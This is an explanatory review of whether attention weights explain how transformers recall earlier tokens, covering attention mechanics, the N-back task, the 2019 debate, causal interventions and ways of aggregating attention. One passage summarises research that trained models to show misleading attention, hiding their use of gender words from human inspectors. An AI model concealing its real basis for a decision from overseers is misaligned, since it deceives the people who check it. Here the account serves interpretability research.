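# Whether attention weights explain how transformers recall earlier tokens

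## How a transformer looks back at earlier tokens

Nearly every large language model in current use is a transformer, a kind of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. The prediction often depends on information from much earlier in the text, such as a name from the first paragraph or a figure from a table. Attention is the component that brings this information forward. At each position, it gives every earlier position a number between 0 and 1, called the attention weight. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these weights and draw them as a map over the text.

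Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) remarked in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Since 2019, researchers have argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all, so a map of these weights may not show what the model is recalling. Recall tasks are a convenient test because the experimenter knows which earlier token, called the source token, holds the answer and can check whether attention fell on it.

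### One attention head, step by step

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, at any depth, as the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights and output. In the original base model, the residual stream had 512 entries, and each of the eight heads in a layer worked with vectors of 64 entries.

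For one position, a head does the following:

1. It multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a learned matrix. The result is the query.
2. It multiplies the residual stream at every position up to and including the current one by two more learned matrices. Each position thereby gets a key and a value vector.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. This is the position's score.
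4. It passes the scores through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. These are the attention weights.
5. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products.
6. It multiplies the sum by a last learned matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

With the queries, keys and value vectors of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the steps from score to weighted sum fit in one line:

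Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 an unscaled score of 8 or −8 would not be unusual. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the softmax into a region where the gradients, which the network learns from, become extremely small.

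Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 1.39 and 0. Raising e to the power of each score gives about 4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.8 and 0.2. Only the difference between the scores affects the weights. The weights always sum to 1, even when no earlier token is useful, and in that case the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but carries little information.

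This calculation has two separable parts, as Elhage and colleagues emphasize, and that separation is what matters most for recall. The query and key determine which positions a head draws on, while the value vector and output matrix determine what the head moves from there. An attention map shows the weights but not the content moved. Above the first layer, even the positions need careful interpretation, because the residual stream at the twelfth token may also contain material that lower layers moved there from the eleven tokens before it.

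### Weight and contribution

The two tokens from the earlier example, A and B, have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2.0 after multiplication by the output matrix, then A contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and B contributes one of length 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40. B's contribution to the residual stream is therefore five times as large as A's, even though the attention map shows four times as much weight on A.

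In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring attention by this product of weight and length instead of by weight alone. They tested the measure on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia, using BERT, an early transformer in which each position attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The separator token, a marker that closes each paragraph and has no meaning of its own, received a remarkably large share of the attention weight but contributed little when measured by the product. Its vector tended to be short where its weight was high (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out.

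For ordinary words the same correlation was −0.06, so there was no such cancellation. Vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average, which makes the twentyfold gap between A and B extreme, although in the most variable head the longest vector was about thirteen times the shortest. The weight may therefore be a tolerable guide to the size of a contribution for ordinary words in BERT. It is most misleading for the special tokens, which receive much of the weight.

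The product of attention weight and vector length measures how much a token adds, but not how much it affects the answer. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them. Each head also reads only a small part of the residual stream, so a long vector may lie in directions that no later head reads.

### Why failed recall is not simple forgetting

The recurrent networks that preceded the transformer carried everything forward in a hidden state that they updated at every step, so later tokens could overwrite information from earlier ones. A transformer keeps the key and value vectors of earlier positions, and a single layer connects any position to any earlier one. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) infers that if the whole sequence stays in the input, a failure of recall must arise when the model retrieves an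 earlier item and uses it to decide.

Earlier text remains available to a transformer as long as it fits into the model's input. However, an attention head reads the residual stream at an earlier token's position rather than the token itself, and the needed detail may be there in a form that the head's matrices do not extract.

In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the psychology of memory to classify the possible outcomes of recall. They treat the query as a retrieval cue, the key as the index of a stored item, and the value vector as the item's content. Recall succeeds if the cue matches the index and the content is present. If the content is present but the match fails, the result resembles ordinary forgetting, or a word on the tip of the tongue. They conjecture that hallucination corresponds to a successful match when the right content is absent.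 This is only an analogy, but it is useful for reading attention maps. A failed match should leave a trace in the attention weights, whereas the weights may look the same when content is missing as when recall succeeds.

### The N-back task

Psychologists call the ability to hold and update a few items for a task working memory. One of their standard tests of it is the N-back task, which goes back to a study by Wayne Kirchner in 1958. Participants see a series of letters and say of each one whether it equals the letter N steps earlier. Here is a short 2-back series:

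| Position | Letter | Letter two steps back | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | none | no match |
| 2 | f | none | no match |
| 3 | k | b | no match |
| 4 | f | f | match |
| 5 | r | k | no match |
| 6 | k | f | no match |

The k at position 6 is a lure because it repeats a letter from three steps back instead of two. People make false alarms most often on lures, and Gong interprets such an error as a sign that the person remembered the letter but confused its position. The task is useful for studying language models because the source token is always a known distance back. At position 6, the source token is the f at position 4, so an experimenter can compare the attention weight on that f with the weight on the k at position 3.

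The model must find the source token and compare it with the current letter. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) had their models name both letters in every answer, which helps distinguish retrieval errors from comparison errors. They also warn that a low score does not necessarily indicate a memory limit. A model given 2-back instructions may consistently carry out 1-back instead, so it scores badly even though it correctly retrieves the letter one position back.

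Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because most letters are not matches. In the series that Hu and Lewis used, 8 of the 24 letters were. A model that said "match" at random on one letter in twenty would still be right about 65% of the time. The usual remedy is sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true matches that the model reports as matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve below which that proportion of the area lies, so z(0.5) = 0. Across fourteen of Gong's models at 2-back and 3-back, the median hit rate is 0.81 and the median false-alarm rate is 0.23. Since z(0.81) is about 0.88 and z(0.23) is about −0.74, d′, the difference between them, is about 1.62. The random answerer has a hit rate and a false-alarm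 rate of 0.05 each, so its d′ is 0. Separate counts are needed to distinguish false alarms on lures from those on other letters, because d′ combines them.

### Three claims about attention and recall

The statement that attention explains recall can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The correlational claim is that attention to the source token goes along with correct recall. The answer is right more often on trials where the source token gets more weight, or in models where it generally does. The causal claim is that changing the attention changes recall. A third claim is that attention explains why recall fails. If so, we would expect that on failed trials the weight went somewhere else and this led to the wrong answer.

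These fit rather well into the scheme in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has associations on the bottom rung, the effects of interventions on the next, and counterfactuals on the top. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. In the paper's example, a classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes the refusal.

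Attention to the source token can correlate with correct recall without causing it. For example, better-trained models might both place more weight on the source token and answer more accurately. Less obviously, recall can depend on an attention head even when misdirected attention in that head doesn't cause most of the errors. Suppose that removing a head reduces a model's accuracy to chance, but that on 90 of the intact model's 100 errors, the head gives most of its weight to the source token. Misdirected attention in that head cannot explain those 90 errors, even though the model needs the head for recall.

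Observation alone can therefore count heavily against the claim about errors, because an experimenter only has to record where the attention weight went on the failed trials. Establishing the claim would require redirecting the attention on those same trials and finding that the answers come out right. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, though with a neural network an experimenter can at least rerun the same input with the attention weights altered.

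### Ablation and activation patching

Testing the causal claim requires an intervention, and two kinds are common. One is ablation, which removes a component. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many inputs, which removes any information specific to the current input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If d′ drops when a few heads are ablated but doesn't change when randomly chosen heads are, the model was relying on those few.

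Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one component's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the component's own. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Unlike ablation, this method controls for what the prompts have in common, such as being in English and stating where something is. For the N-back task, Gong uses two sequences that differ only in the letter N steps back, so that the correct answer flips. Gong then copies a single head's output from one run into the other and measures how much of the difference between the two runs it restores.

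Copying from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can supply the source letter, patching in one of them may restore the answer, but removing one changes nothing because the other still supplies the letter. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that sufficiency without necessity arises from this kind of redundancy. Trained models can be redundant too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when an experimenter ablates the head that normally performs the task, and they cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

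The measured effect of one component also depends on the state of the others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan and Arbour, 2026) demonstrates this on a much-studied group of heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Patching entirely missed some components whose importance depends on others, and it overstated the importance of some other components. A small effect from a single head is therefore weak evidence that the head does not matter.

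Both techniques have a more basic limitation as tests of attention weights. Researchers usually apply them to a head's whole output, which combines the weights with the value vectors. If ablating a head destroys recall, the head was needed, but the result doesn't show whether the weights or the value vectors mattered. Testing the weights themselves requires leaving the value vectors in place. Dinh and colleagues do this by swapping the keys between two prompts while keeping the values. Gong divides the scores of selected heads by a temperature below 1 before the softmax, which sharpens the attention.

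For tokens A and B, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference between the scores and changes the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.94 and 0.06. The contributions become 0.09 and 0.12, so B still contributes more even though A gets nearly all of the attention.

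## The first tests of attention as an explanation, 2019 to 2022

Before 2019, many researchers displayed attention weights as a heat map over the text and presented the darkest words as the reason for the model's output. Two independent studies in 2019 tested whether those words were responsible. Most of the models they tested were recurrent text classifiers with three stages. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states. A final layer turns the sum into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

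### Comparing weights with other measures, and replacing them

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much deleting the word changes the output. They compared the resulting rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For sentences from film reviews, τ between attention and gradient averaged about 0.4, so the rankings agreed on roughly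 70% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the two figures rose to about 0.69 and 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement, because it can mix information from every other word into a word's hidden state before the attention layer weighs that state.

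One of Jain and Wallace's tasks, the simplest of the bAbI question-answering tasks, resembles recall because a single fact in a short text supports the answer. The recurrent model answered every question correctly, yet τ was only 0.23. However, a model could give its highest weight to the source token and still get a low τ, because τ also counts pairs of irrelevant words, whose order is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem, but replied that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher.

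For the second test, they first shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times and often found that the prediction barely moved. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the learned ones that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a binary classifier, the core of the search is:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

Here α stands for the learned weights, α̃ for the replacements and ŷ for the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they give weight to none of the same words. For many texts, the search found replacement weights with a JSD close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the learned weights emphasised the word "waste", and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Replacement weights that emphasised "was" also gave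 a probability of 0.01.

Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights for these records did change the prediction, probably because a few words reliably indicate the diagnosis.

### Erasing weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deliberately chose a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states by importance, not how those states relate to the original words. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The tasks were to identify the topic of a question or the rating in a review, with five or ten possible classes.

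The final attention layer in their main model weighs whole sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, which is some evidence that attention explains the output. However, in 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the predicted class, even though the model typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. This may be partly because several sentences each contain enough evidence for the prediction.

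Serrano and Smith erased sets of hidden states, starting from the top of a ranking and continuing until the class changed, which should take few erasures if the ranking is good. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In all sixteen models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, which don't mix information between tokens before the attention layer, the attention ranking generally did at least as well as the gradient ranking. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

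### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected the argument from replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had generated new weights separately for each text and inserted them into a model whose other parts had been trained with the original ones. No trained model had produced the replacements. A binary classifier also reduces a text to one number, and a film review in their data averages 179 words, so, unsurprisingly, many combinations of weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

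Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In one, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. They excluded both datasets from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In another test, they trained eight copies of a model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the learned weights already varied widely between copies, which makes Jain and Wallace's divergent weights less remarkable there. For the short film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable.

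The third test was an adversary, a complete model trained to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. For each text, its training minimises

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

where a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far their predictions differ, KL measures how far their weights differ, and λ determines how much the difference in weights counts. Such adversaries did exist. On long film reviews, one reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with an average JSD of 0.405. But pushing the weights further apart disturbed the predictions more than it had in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, which therefore exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

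Finally, they transferred weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. The table gives the F1 scores:

| Task | Original model, learned weights | Original model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
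| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped on all four tasks, but the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks. This is good evidence that ordinary training places attention on informative words, but it does not show that the original model relied on them. The adversary for long film reviews scored 0.905 when it used its own weights, so a recurrent model can predict just as well with its attention elsewhere.

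### Faithful and plausible explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately represents how the model reached its output. The fact that other weights can give the same prediction is a serious objection if the explanation has to be faithful, but not if it only has to be plausible.

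Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should test faithfulness and plausibility separately. They pointed out that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They imagined a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this map, although it reveals nothing about how the model works. The same reasoning limits what follows from *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), which based its negative conclusion largely on experiments testing how well people understand a model.

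Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built models whose attention was plausible but not faithful. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the forbidden words, so the penalty grows as m approaches 1. One model was trained to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies, and gender helped predict the answer. With ordinary training, the model put 50.3% of its attention on gender words such as "she" and "Mr." and was right 96.4% of the time. The penalty cut that share to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model given no gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model must still have been using them. Three graduate students looked at the ordinary model's heat maps and judged that gender had influenced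 66% of the predictions. For the penalised model, the figure was 0%, yet they rated its highlighted words 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the ordinary model's. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested recall directly, using recurrent networks that had to reproduce a random sequence in reverse order, so the source token for each output is known. An ordinary network gave the source token 94.1% of the attention and made no errors. A penalised network gave it 0.01% and was still right 99.8% of the time, compared with 88.1% for a network with equal weights. In some of the penalised networks, the attention fell one or two positions away from the source token, because the recurrent encoder had already moved the information there. A model without such an encoder instead made the vectors of the forbidden words longer,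 which compensated for their low weights.

### The case for input attribution

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention for this purpose at all. Most of the papers in the dispute wanted to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Input-attribution methods, also called saliency methods, are designed to do exactly that. A simple one multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to a word's input vector by the vector itself:

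saliency of word i = ∇ₓᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the word, while the product estimates how much the word contributed to this particular output. Other methods delete the word, or pass credit for the output back through the network layer by layer. These methods typically cover the whole path from input to output, whereas attention weights describe only one step, at which the hidden states may already contain information from other words. The extra effort is a weak reason to use attention weights instead, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

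Input attribution has its own problems. Some attribution methods are unreliable, and deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, which may be enough to change the output. For recall, the argument for input attribution is persuasive only if the aim is to establish that the source token affected the answer. An attribution score for that token does not show which head found it, or whether a wrong answer arose in the search or in the later comparison. Bastings and Filippova themselves considered attention's role inside a model a legitimate subject of research.

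### How far the results apply to language models

A recurrent classifier can carry information from word to word without attention, so attention may be dispensable. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so a model that did not attend to earlier tokens could not recall them. The finding that equal weights do almost as well therefore does not apply to transformers as a whole. Even among older models, it depended on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which equal weights substantially degraded translation, while random weights made little difference to text classification.

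The argument from replaced weights is also weaker for recall. A language model chooses among thousands of possible tokens, and the answer often depends on a single source token. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that Jain and Wallace found it much harder to shuffle the weights without changing the answer in question answering over news articles, where the answers are more open-ended. However, changing the weights in one head may still leave the answer unchanged, because heads can be redundant.

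The mixing problem still applies to transformers, because their layers also move information between positions. Attention one position away from the source token might be a mistake, or it might pick up information that a lower layer moved there. This ambiguity matters in the N-back task, where lures are often exactly one position from the source token. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements on BERT show that attention weights and contributions still differ in transformers too.

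Pruthi and colleagues showed that BERT, too, can rely on a token while attending to it very little, although they restricted which tokens could attend to each other. Their results don't show that training usually produces this pattern, because language models are not normally penalized for attending to the source token. Without that penalty, the reversing network attended to the source token almost exclusively.

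Serrano and Smith's test measures whether a model's decision changes. They warned that this is too coarse for a language model, where almost any intervention might alter the next token. Changes in the probability of the right answer are more informative.

Having many heads also creates a problem that the classifiers did not have, because methods that combine weights across heads and layers have to choose how to summarize them. In the version of BERT that Pruthi and colleagues trained without a penalty, for example, gender words received 13.9% of the attention on average across heads, but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to use a certain word, reports that among the cases where most violations occurred, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model violated the instruction and 0.012 when it complied.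 The overall amount of attention therefore does not account for the violations, but an average over all heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

### Later views of the dispute

The early reviews mostly advised caution. *Order in the Court* (2021) noted that the criticism had prompted attempts to improve attention as an explanation, for example by making the weights sparser or accounting for the length of the vectors. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urged researchers to be extremely careful with attention patterns, but considered them useful for diagnosing a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input, provided the right part is known. In recall tasks, the right part is known.

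More recent authors have not reached a consensus. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) approaches the question mathematically, observing that both sides in 2019 relied mainly on experiments. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) describe the debate as ongoing. They hold that attention weights do not directly determine the output but contain information that other explanation methods can use.

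Five years after her reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe returned to the subject with Saphra in *Mechanistic?* (2024). They write that some of the known problems have long-standing solutions, such as including the model's context when computing attention measures. They add that newer studies still present attention patterns as maps of important tokens, but more often check them with causal experiments. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) also recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions on heads to test them. Researchers had already run such interventions in 2024 by masking retrieval heads, which attend to the token the model is about to copy. Kadem and Zheng caution that this evidence is limited too, because other heads can compensate.

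## Adding up attention across layers and heads, 2020 to 2026

The text classifiers at the centre of the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer, so they produced one set of weights for each text. A transformer produces a separate set for every head in every layer. BERT-base, the model in many of the studies below, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for each text. An analyst who wants one number for how much the model attended to the source token has to combine these maps, and the result depends heavily on the method used to combine them.

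### Mixing across positions

Above the first layer, a column in an attention map no longer stands for a single word, because lower layers have mixed in information from others. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this mixing goes in BERT. They computed how sensitive the vector e at position j is to each input word x, and expressed this as a share:

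share of word i in position j = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Across 408 short texts, a word's median share at its own position, estimated from gradients, was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. These figures are rough because gradients measure sensitivity, not the amount of information.

An upper-layer vector usually still identifies its original word, even though most of what shaped it came from other words. In the last two layers, the original word still contributed more than any other single word at about 70% of positions. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to convert last-layer vectors back into input vectors, and the nearest match within the same text was the right word 93% of the time.

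On average, the closest neighbours contributed most to this mixture, which matters for N-back lures right next to the source token. In a decoder transformer, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so information moves only forward. The source letter may reach the position just after the source token, but it cannot reach any earlier position. Attention to a lure N+1 steps back is therefore easier to interpret as a mistake than attention to a lure N−1 steps back.

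### One example, several answers

This example has three tokens and two layers with one head each. The table shows the attention weights in layer 1 and the weights from token 3 in layer 2.

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from token 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, from token 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

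Token 3's attention to token 2 is 0.10 in the last layer, 0.45 when averaged over the two layers and 0.80 when the maximum is taken. The last layer gives the lowest figure because position 3 mostly attends to itself in layer 2, and the head in layer 1 has already brought information from token 2 to that position.

The same choice arises across the heads of one layer. If αₕ is the weight that head h gives to the source token and H is the number of heads, the two usual summaries are

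mean = (1/H) Σₕ αₕ and maximum = maxₕ αₕ

Averaging attention across heads is appropriate if all heads matter equally. This is rarely plausible for recall, where a few heads may do most of the retrieval. The other heads then dilute the mean, as they did for gender words in the BERT model of Pruthi and colleagues. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but the result depends on a single head, which may have no effect on the answer.

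The maximum and the mean also depend on the number of heads. Adding heads can raise the maximum but cannot lower it, so a larger model may appear to attend more strongly simply because it has more heads. The mean can fall if most of the added heads do something unrelated to the task. The retrieval score and mean retrieval attention (MRAT), which were designed for recall, avoid part of the problem by scoring each head separately.

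### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. In attention rollout, they average the weights over the heads of each layer to get a matrix A. They then add the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and represents the residual stream carrying each position's vector forward. Finally, they multiply the layers together:

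Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

rollout = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

In the example, the third row of layer 2 becomes [0.05, 0.05, 0.9], and the second column of layer 1 becomes 0, 0.75 and 0.4. Rollout from token 3 to token 2 is therefore

0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.40

Nearly all of this comes from the path through position 3. Without the identity matrix, the product would be 0.69, so the result depends heavily on how rollout treats the residual stream. Rollout assumes that each weight is the share of information that moves and that the residual stream carries exactly half of the total in every layer, but neither assumption follows from how a transformer works.

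Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from token 3 down to token 2. The narrowest pipe limits each path. In the example, 0.4 can flow through position 3 and 0.05 through position 2, for a total of 0.45. This equals the mean only by coincidence. The method calculates the flow to each token separately, so the three values here, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.55, sum to more than 1. Flow is also slow to compute. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by about sixteen, compared with four for rollout.

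Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention from the position that the classifier reads. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage almost disappeared in a compressed version of BERT trained to recognise sentiment, where all three last-layer correlations with input gradients were between 0.09 and 0.14.

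In one of their examples, the model chose the wrong verb form, and both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Replacing this noun with a singular one flipped the model's decision. This supports the map's explanation of the error, but the evidence comes from only one sentence, and the experimenters changed the input rather than the attention.

Abnar and Zuidema themselves noted a further problem with decoders. Their own model did not mask later tokens. In a decoder, which does, the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it in the rollout calculation stays there. Suppose that each of three tokens divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it, in twelve identical layers. Rollout from token 3 then assigns about 94% to token 1, 5% to token 2 and 1% to token 3, although no head gives the first token extra weight. Abnar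 and Zuidema advise anyone applying either method to a decoder to normalise first for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

### Weights multiplied by vector length

Rollout uses the weights but ignores the value vectors. The measure of Kobayashi and colleagues, the product of weight and vector length, also extends to several heads. Let fₕ(xⱼ) be the value vector from position j in head h after multiplication by the output matrix. The contribution of position j to the whole layer is then

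‖Σₕ αₕ fₕ(xⱼ)‖

The measure adds the contributions from different heads before taking the length of the result, so contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the model. It still equates length with influence, and it covers only one layer.

Their second experiment is close to a recall task. In a German-to-English translation model, they took the German word with the highest score for each English word and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. They read the scores both when the model predicts the English word and one step later, when it takes that word as input to predict the next. The table gives the alignment error rate in percent, where lower is better.

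| Moment and layer | Weight alone | Weight and vector length |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the word, average layer | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Predicting the word, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Reading the word, average layer | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Reading the word, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Including vector length reduced the error by 5 to 8 points in every row. Choosing the right layer and moment made a bigger difference. An analyst who looked only at the moment of prediction would have concluded that the model aligns words rather badly.

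The best layer is easy to identify when a reference alignment exists. Without one, Kobayashi and colleagues could choose the layer with the largest average contributions. This was the best layer at the moment of reading, with an error rate of 25.0%, but the layer chosen this way at the moment of prediction had an error rate of 83.0%.

In BERT, rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between vector length and frequency rank was 0.75, while attention weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06). If the same holds in a language model, equal weights on a rare name and a common word do not imply equal contributions.

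### Effective attention

Part of an attention map may have no effect at all on the head's output. Suppose a head's value vectors have 64 entries and the text has 100 tokens. The head then uses 100 weights to produce a result that can vary in at most 64 independent directions. At least 36 directions remain in which the weights could change without changing the output, or 35 if they must still sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues proved that for texts longer than the value vectors, infinitely many sets of weights can generally produce the same output. They proposed removing the part with no effect:

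A T = (A∥ + A⊥) T = A⊥ T

T contains the transformed value vector of each token, A∥ is the part of the attention weights that gives zero when multiplied by T, and A⊥ is the effective attention. When a text has fewer tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, effective attention normally equals ordinary attention. The correction would therefore change little for a short N-back series unless long instructions precede it.

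In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks sharply at the separator token. Brunner and colleagues found that this peak vanishes from the effective attention. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) extended the comparison to five language-understanding tasks, using a classifier to sort attention maps by visual pattern. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of maps with mainly vertical stripes, which usually indicate attention to special tokens, was 27.9% for raw attention and 11.5% for effective attention. The share with blocks of attention within a sentence rose from 4.5% to 32.6%.

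The corrections do not fully agree on how much the classification token, a marker at the start of every BERT input, matters. Sun and Marasović found that effective attention to this token was similar to raw attention. Its contribution was small when measured by weight and vector length. The two results are compatible, since a short vector can still have some effect on the output.

The proof shows that different attention weights can produce the same output. It is sometimes taken to mean that the weights are arbitrary, but the queries and keys fix them completely for a given input. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace therefore applies here too, since the alternative weights may not be ones that any trained model would compute. A practical drawback of effective attention is that its entries can be negative or greater than 1, so they cannot be read as shares.

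### Gradient-weighted maps

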